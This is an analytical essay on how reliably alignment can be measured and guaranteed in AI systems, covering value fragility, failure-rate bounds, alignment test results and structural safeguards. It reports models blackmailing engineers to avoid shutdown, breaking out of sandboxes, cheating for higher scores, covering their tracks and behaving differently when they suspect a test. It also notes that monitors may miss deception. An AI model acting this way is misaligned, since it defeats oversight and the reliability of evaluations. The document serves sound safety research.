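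The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Some tidy arrangement of a room is nearly always possible, even though one exact arrangement may not be. If the agent could reach even one broad category half the time, the bound in the example above would fall from 4 billion bits to 8. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe objective is out of reach, though a low bound wouldn't prove that the objective is safe.

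### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalized for diverging from them. Some learned reward and some positive amount of optimization give a better result than the contemporary value, however few bits the designers can supply. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Even a little information can then shift the agent toward the better ones, while the penalty keeps it from searching for extreme outcomes.

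This matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward and amount of optimization exist. It gives no method for finding them and no estimate of how much value designers would gain. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to update the reward while the agent operates, since their impossibility result covers only objectives fixed in advance. They leave open whether that result applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen parameters, which no longer explicitly maximize anything.

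### Whether nearly right values are good enough

The same question came up earlier in a dispute about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that unless human values shape the future in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky imagines one mind that has nearly all human values except boredom and replays one highly optimized experience forever, and another that values the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries. He claims that any one of several such omissions would be enough to destroy all value, though not every omission would.

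Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples show what happens when a component is missing, and that training on many examples tends to produce smaller errors. Leaving out the nose ruins a drawing of a face, but networks that learn from photographs rarely leave out noses. Human values also differ between people, so Grace describes them as a region rather than a point. An AI system's values don't have to match a given person's exactly, and more data brings them closer. Grace makes an exception for a system that hides different goals during training, whose values could be arbitrarily far off.

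Both can be right, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between novelty (x) and pleasure (y), and the true value is √(xy), which is at most 50.

| Error in the learned value | What the agent does | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 | Splits the resources 55 to 45 | 49.7 |
| Novelty is missing | Spends everything on pleasure | 0 |
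| An extra good, worth 0.4 per unit | Ignores the extra good | 50 |
| An extra good, worth 0.6 per unit | Spends everything on the extra good | 0 |

Getting the weights slightly wrong reduces the true value by 0.5%, while omitting novelty reduces it to zero. The extra good is harmless as long as it is worth less than the 0.5 per unit of resources that the agent gets from novelty and pleasure. *On the fragility of values* makes a related point, that fully specified true values are fairly robust to the addition of another goal. In the model, though, that robustness can end abruptly. If a more capable agent finds a way to produce the extra good with fewer resources, the good's worth per unit of resources might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true value would drop from 50 to 0 without any change in the learned objective.

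Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on an agent that maximizes its expected utility over the whole future, and on errors that remove a component or add one that outcompetes the rest. Grace's argument depends on errors staying small where the agent ends up. The face analogy doesn't test that, because generated faces are typical samples from a network, whereas a maximizer would look for the image with the highest possible score. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that classifiers were confident about and found ones that people could not recognize.

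Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that long-term consequentialist values are fragile under extreme optimization, but denies that developers need to build systems that have them. Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject options like resisting shutdown or seizing power. These motivations apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes, and they only have to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs the system actually encounters. Likewise, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though some specially made images fool it. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues doesn't apply to this kind of objective, because it covers only rewards for outcomes. This kind of objective also resembles the ranked utilities, where slightly wrong scores can still produce exactly safe choices.

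Carlsmith's position depends on keeping long-term goals weak enough, and on the refusals carrying over to new situations, including the first one in which a failure would be disastrous. If a system has some long-term goal, it may search for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems that are smarter than people and have strange motivations.

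## Error rates measured in trained models, and what a count of zero shows

Developers who rely on a system's refusals, as Carlsmith proposes, need to know how often those refusals fail. They usually find out by testing the model many times and counting failures. For some kinds of misbehavior, the count is now zero. A count of zero limits how high the failure rate can be, but it proves that the rate is zero only if the tests cover every possible input.

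### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use. The chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly log(20)/n, or about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper, multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, so a model with ten million uses a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails 100 times a day would pass all 10,000 tests about 90% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the model fails at most once a day would take 30 million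 clean tests.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If developers ask 100 questions 100 times each, they get 10,000 answers but learn about only 100 questions. When a few questions cause all the failures, the bound on the share of such questions is 3%. If the judge checking the answers notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A language model's softmax keeps the true rate of harmful answers above zero unless developers mask those answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. An estimate of exactly zero has infinite error on a logarithmic scale, so the paper proposes a way of grading estimates that gives even a zero estimate a finite score.

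### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. Of two queries that have never produced a harmful answer, one may have a probability of one in a million and the other one in ten thousand. The highest of these probabilities show how quickly the risk grows as the number of queries increases.

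Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of n. Along this line, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be about 2.67 at n = 10,000 and 1.78 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, even though nobody had seen it in testing.

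One test of this used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all settings tested, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions had smaller errors.

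These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Attackers who adapt to the model would break the assumption that both come from the same source. The method also can't forecast a rate of zero, because a rising line always implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with this method. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and used an automated judge to mark the answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

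| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase could come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

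Their more efficient method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, and the weighted average is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In contrast, 500 samples from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But rewording a request, even innocently, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. *Quantifying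 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise found that estimates for twelve models varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays past conversations with it so that testers don't have to choose prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, this simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for GPT-5.4. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 and the extreme errors as about a factor of ten. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. Even if a single model completed that many without a failure, the rule of three would still allow up to about 23 failures a day at ten million uses a day.

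### Tasks small enough to check completely

Some tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test a model on every one. Addition modulo 113 takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of these pairs and tested them on the rest. The networks first memorized the training pairs, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues, who described this delayed learning in 2022, reported perfect generalization on similar small arithmetic tables.

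A perfect score here has no margin of statistical error, because the test includes every pair. But the score must be perfect before rounding. With about 8,900 test pairs, a network could get four wrong and still have an accuracy of 100.0% to one decimal place.

When a network's top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least log 2, or 0.693 nats. One mistake among 8,900 test pairs therefore adds at least log 2 / 8,900, or about 0.00008 nats, to the average loss. A network with an average loss below that has every test pair right, even though its loss isn't zero and none of its probabilities is exactly 1.

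### Networks with no errors in 20 million samples

Random tests can be misleading when the inputs can't all be checked. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The labels have no noise and the right rule is simple.

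A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new random points, so by the rule of three its error rate was at most about 1.5 in ten million. The researchers then searched for errors by starting from a correctly classified point and moving it along its own sphere in whatever direction most increased the loss. They found some, and on the inner sphere the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

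Errors can be so rare and still lie close to typical points because of the geometry of high dimensions. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. A cap that covers one ten-millionth of the surface has its edge only about 0.23 from the equator parallel to it, so a typical point is about 0.23 from the cap. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other error region of the same area is farther away on average. A network can therefore move its errors much farther from typical points only by making them much rarer.

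The researchers also trained a network with squared units, whose boundary between the two classes is always an ellipsoid. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if 500 coefficients, one for each axis, all lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in that range. The researchers therefore knew from the formula, rather than from tests, that the network classified all of the infinitely many points on the spheres correctly. The learned coefficients could be imprecise because each only had to fall within a range.

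The same kind of network, trained instead on one million points, had 325 coefficients outside the range and also made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, although one of their figure captions gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of 10⁻¹¹. At 10⁻²⁰, testing a billion random points per second would take about 3,000 years to find the first error. An error that rare matters if someone is searching for it but not if inputs arrive at random, which is the difference between worst-case and average error.

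Further training could also introduce errors into a network that had none. When the researchers started training the second network from coefficients that were all in range, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps their search found errors again.

### Alignment training that reaches zero on one test

Nobody has a formula for the boundary between good and bad behavior in a large language model, so developers have to rely on tests. One set of tests puts a model in a fictional situation where it has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid the unethical option. They measured its average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and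 framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of refusals in similar situations | 15% |
| About as much, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The refusals in the second row showed the behavior that the tests look for, yet they helped little. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that more closely resembled the tests, even though in the advice data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehavior was 19%.

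Training on situations like the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests without improving the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behavior. Similarly, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such situations, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Once developers train on a test, its questions are no longer a fair sample of the situations the model will face, so the rule of three no longer applies to real use.

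Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, while Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues write that such a score is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations." In a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers explored a broader range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

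### Rates that are low but above zero

Harder tests still produce failures in the newest models. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

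With 1,800 scenarios, the sampling error on 3.1% is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the results don't distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. These figures don't estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary work, where tasks seldom require breaking them.

Other tests give very different rates. The security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often models cheat to get a better score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. If a model cheats in only one situation in a hundred, 25 randomly chosen scenarios would include no such situation 78% of the time.

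Monitoring of real use covers more situations. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At ten million completions a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 completions with such actions daily. Anthropic found no cases of overtly malicious action, deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. That zero depends on what the monitor can detect, and a monitor is most likely to miss deception.

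### Models that suspect a test

Another problem is that models often realize they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

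Suppose a model detects that it is being tested in a share s of n trials, never mistakes real use for a test, and always behaves well when it detects a test. Only the other (1 − s)n trials provide information about real use, so if all n trials are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is 3/((1 − s)n). With 10,000 trials and s = 80%, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or from 3,000 possible failures a day to 15,000. If the model detects every test, clean results give no bound on the failure rate in real use.

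Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

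The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they thought the warnings were a trick. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

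OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it measured their failure rates inaccurately. Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, since *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use.

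### From behavior to objectives

Even an accurate failure rate is only indirect evidence about a learned objective. A model that leaves the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios might have a 3.1% chance of leaving in each one, or it might always leave in 3.1% of them and never in the rest. In the second case, the model has a firm preference in particular situations. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeating each scenario many times, because the average over scenarios is the same for both.

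Failures can also come from misunderstanding. Infobae reports that an agent at OpenAI turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it took the instruction to cover the alerts too. The agent may have had exactly the aim its developers wanted, to follow the user's instructions, but misjudged what this one meant. Anthropic drew a similar distinction for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that sometimes broke rules and covered its tracks. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic's researchers had also examined the model's internal activations, which gave them evidence they could not have got from counting failures.

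Good behavior is just as ambiguous. The agent with a compensating term off by −0.02 leaves the off switch alone when interfering carries a penalty of 0.05. If every test includes that penalty, this agent and one with no error would both interfere zero times in a million tests. Only situations where resisting shutdown carries almost no penalty, such as the robot's choice of parking place, would distinguish them.

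## Getting exactness from parts that are not learned

No number of tests can prove that an agent's learned shutdown gap is exactly zero. But designers can guarantee that some quantities are exact by fixing them in the structure of the network or in the ordinary program around it. These guarantees usually cover something narrower than what the designers care about, and the rest still depends on learned judgments.

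### Masking

A softmax over finite scores can't give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a program can force a zero by replacing the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program masks the first, the other two get 2/3 and 1/3. Neither further training nor a clever prompt can raise the masked token's probability above zero, because the program replaces its score whatever the network calculates.

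Developers often use masks to control the format of an answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues note that grammar-constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that fit a given format, enforces that format reliably. But a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In their experiments, badly formatted answers were more likely to contain other mistakes, so a mask that fixed the format would have hidden a useful sign of those mistakes.

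Masks forbid tokens, but designers usually want to forbid actions or meanings. If a mask blocks the command that disables an agent's off switch, the agent might write a script that cuts the switch's power or ask a person to unplug it. Designers could train a classifier to recognize such plans and mask whatever it flags. The masking would still be exact, but the classifier would make mistakes.

### Shared weights

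Designers can also build a network so that two outputs come from the same calculation. If "shut down" and "continue" share a single score, the shutdown gap is exactly 0 before, during and after training. The measure-zero argument doesn't apply, because it requires at least one setting of the weights with a nonzero gap.

A similar method removes a bias toward whichever answer comes first. Suppose a network f reads answers a and b in that order and outputs how strongly it prefers a. The corrected preference is

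g(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(b, a)

Swapping the answers reverses only the sign of g, whatever the weights are. The corrected network may still rank the worse answer higher, but the ranking will be the same in either order.

Sharing a score has the same limitation, because it makes the two outcomes equal only in that score. If the agent's total also includes a learned estimate of electricity costs, for example, that estimate can make the totals differ.

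### Built-in and learned symmetry

Researchers who simulate materials have measured the difference between exact and learned symmetry. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating the whole group should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. Some networks guarantee this by design, while others learn it from rotated examples.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) applies such checks to 64 pretrained models. It reports that networks with built-in rotational symmetry deviate from it only by rounding error, whereas networks that learned the symmetry deviate more.

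Learned symmetry can still be quite accurate. *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (2024) compared a model's predictions for 64 water molecules with the average over many rotations. The energies differed by an average of 5.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, and the symmetry errors in both energy and forces were about a tenth of the model's errors against reference calculations. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), the symmetry error of networks trained on fluid flows fell in every case as training data increased. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) notes that networks without built-in symmetry may never become perfectly symmetric, but can outperform symmetric ones for the same amount of computation.

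Designing a network to have a symmetry doesn't guarantee that it will. Convolutional networks process every part of an image the same way, so shifting the image should shift their internal features. But *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that, after training, vision transformers often respond to shifts more consistently than convolutional networks do, even though they aren't designed this way.

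Built-in symmetry also covers only the transformations that designers include. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that many networks for materials build in rotations but not reflections. In some crystals, mirror symmetry requires one component of the stress to be exactly zero. A network without built-in reflection symmetry can predict a nonzero value, which slowly skews the simulated crystal. Averaging the predictions for the crystal and an inverted copy restores the zero up to rounding error, but doubles the computation.

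Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee correct predictions, since a network that predicts zero energy for every arrangement is perfectly symmetric. Accuracy on reference data isn't enough either. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a model that became more accurate on such data after further training, but its predictions became so inconsistent that simulations failed.

### Equal scores that differ in practice

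The rounding error in these tests comes from storing numbers with limited precision. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) explains that any rounding inside a rotation-symmetric network makes its output depend slightly on orientation. The paper cites a finding that the 16-bit format bf16 reduces the accuracy of UMA, a large materials model, by 20% to 50%.

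Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how the order of addition can affect a language model's results. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers for each request. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Repeating a calculation with the same batch gives identical results.

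The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

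Two mathematically equal scores can differ slightly if the program calculates them separately. If an agent always takes the option with the higher score, whether it shuts down could then depend on how many other people are using the server. The scores stay equal if the program calculates one number and uses it for both options.

Identical arithmetic can also produce an exact zero during training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's answers and another updates its weights, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. Thinking Machines made the two calculations match bit for bit, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two programs' probabilities stayed at exactly 0. An ordinary run that didn't correct for the mismatch collapsed partway through.

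Another solution is to use integers, which processors can add exactly in any order as long as the total doesn't grow too large. Lu and colleagues split each number into 8-bit integers for this reason, although the splitting discards some digits.

### Rounding to a discrete decision

Rounding can remove small errors. Suppose a program rounds the learned shutdown gap to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If the true gap is 0, any error below 0.05 disappears. With 10,000 evenly split judges, the typical error is 0.02, so the rounded gap is exactly 0 about 98.8% of the time. But a true gap of 0.04 also rounds to 0, and when the learned gap is close to 0.05, a tiny error can switch the result between 0 and 0.1.

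Rounding is useful in long calculations because it stops errors from accumulating. Suppose each of 100 steps should add a whole number but also adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program rounds only at the end, the total error has a standard deviation of 1, and the result is right 38% of the time. If it rounds after every step, a step goes wrong only when its own error exceeds 0.5 in either direction, and all 100 steps are right about 99.99% of the time. Digital circuits use the same principle when they read one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1.

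### Voting over repeated steps

Asking a language model the same question several times and taking a vote can sometimes correct a wrong answer, which rounding cannot do. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a step with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, and a program keeps asking until one answer is ahead by k votes.

Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes with exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, which gives

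P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a task with 1,048,575 steps and a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

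A lead of 4 takes only about 4.1 answers per step on average. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more answers per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

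The program accepted an answer only when it had a lead of three votes, and discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. The system completed the whole task without an error.

The result depends on several conditions. The researchers divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. At every step, the right answer had to be more likely than any wrong one, and the errors had to be nearly independent. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice, but in the full task it repeated errors on the same step more often than it would have if the errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced these repeated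 errors.

One step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model misread the order of the disks on one peg and proposed the same illegal move, but it described the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as separate candidates. If the program had compared only the moves, the illegal move would have received more votes.

If a model is wrong more than half the time on some step, and usually in the same way, more votes make the wrong decision more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version for voters whose errors have a shared cause. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, suppose each voter is right 95% of the time on 99% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 1%. With enough voters, the majority is wrong on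 about 1% of questions, and adding more doesn't help.

Different models don't necessarily make independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more on their mistakes, so better models may gain less from voting.

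Copies of the same network are even less useful for a learned objective, because a thousand copies of a reward model with a shutdown gap of 0.02 all have the same gap.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. A language model can write the proofs, and even if most of them are wrong, a checker without bugs will accept only the correct ones. György and colleagues cite formal systems as evidence that flawless deduction is possible.

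The proof applies to the formalized statement, which may not be what the person who wrote it meant. In the proof language Lean, for example, natural numbers cannot be negative, and 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone represents bank balances as natural numbers, they can easily prove that no account is ever overdrawn, whatever the bank does. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because they make any statement provable.

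György and colleagues point out that formal systems also need every relevant fact to be stated explicitly. A formal system cannot conclude from "all buildings have windows" that a particular house has windows unless someone has added that a house is a building. A language model can supply the missing fact from its knowledge of ordinary language, but that knowledge is learned and may be wrong.

### Absolute constraints

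The same problem affects a rule such as "never kill," because the system has to judge which actions count as killing. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training systems with such absolute constraints. The agent first compares actions by how badly it expects them to violate its duties, and considers their other benefits only when the expected violations are equal.

Taken literally, this ranking would stop the agent from driving to a supermarket, because staying at home is slightly less likely to kill someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected violations. Suppose one expected death counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A one-in-a-million risk of a death then rounds to 0, so the agent can drive if the trip is useful. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people counts as 10, and no benefit can justify it when a safe alternative exists. Rounding also creates ties, which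 a strict ranking needs and learned scores almost never produce.

Such an agent can prefer that nobody presses its shutdown button, but it has a duty not to interfere and another to obey. Unlike utility indifference, this design doesn't require the agent to value the two outcomes exactly equally.

Barrington defends the constraints mainly as protection against misalignment. If an AI system aims to kill millions of people, either its designers want this too or the system is misaligned. For example, the designers might put the chance that they would want such an act at one in a million, and the chance that the system would wrongly aim for it at one in a thousand. If the system does aim for it, misalignment is then about a thousand times more likely than the designers wanting it, so a ban would nearly always prevent a mistake.

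One objection is that these agents behave irrationally. In Barrington's example, an agent points a revolver at someone. One of the gun's 100 chambers is loaded. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing kills this person but saves many others. Otherwise, firing only frightens the person. The agent would not fire if it knew the bullet was in the first chamber, because of its duty, or if it knew the bullet was elsewhere, because firing would do no good. But when it doesn't know, it rounds the 1% risk to 0 and fires to save the others. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an act is right whether or not some fact is true, it is also right when the fact is unknown. Barrington accepts this but replies that the agent isn't failing by its own standards, because it judges acts by its duties as well as by their outcomes.

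Barrington suggests two ways to train these agents. One punishes risky actions, such as prescribing a headache remedy that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when they turn out well. The other uses two networks, a "maximizer" that proposes actions and a "vetoer" that blocks those with an unacceptable expected violation. The limit on risk is fixed, but the vetoer's estimate of the risk is learned. A maximizer that searches enough harmful plans will probably find some whose risk the vetoer underestimates, like the agent that compared 10,000 ways of interfering with its off switch.

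Barrington expects the maximizer to learn which actions the vetoer blocks and stop valuing them. But the same training could teach it which harmful actions the vetoer misses. Barrington acknowledges that such agents will look for loopholes, so designers must define the duties precisely and train the agent adequately to follow them. A ban on killing, for instance, might lead an agent to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. An agent might also take a hundred actions that each have a 1% risk of killing someone. Each risk rounds to 0, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 63%. Barrington suggests allowing less risk from each new action once the agent has taken some risks.

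### Checking an arbitrary agent

Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate a safety condition, even when the condition is precisely defined. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P one step at a time and violates the condition if and only if P finishes. A checker that worked for all such agents could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

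The theorem is about arbitrary agents, including ones that attackers have modified. It doesn't prevent designers from proving that a particular agent is safe. For example, they can easily verify that a program that only prints "off" never disables its switch. A checker can also avoid mistakes by answering "unknown" for some agents.

Checking becomes possible in principle when the question covers only a fixed number of steps. If an agent makes one random yes-or-no choice at each step and its environment has no randomness, there are 1,024 possible histories after 10 steps, and a program can check them all. After 100 steps there are about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one.

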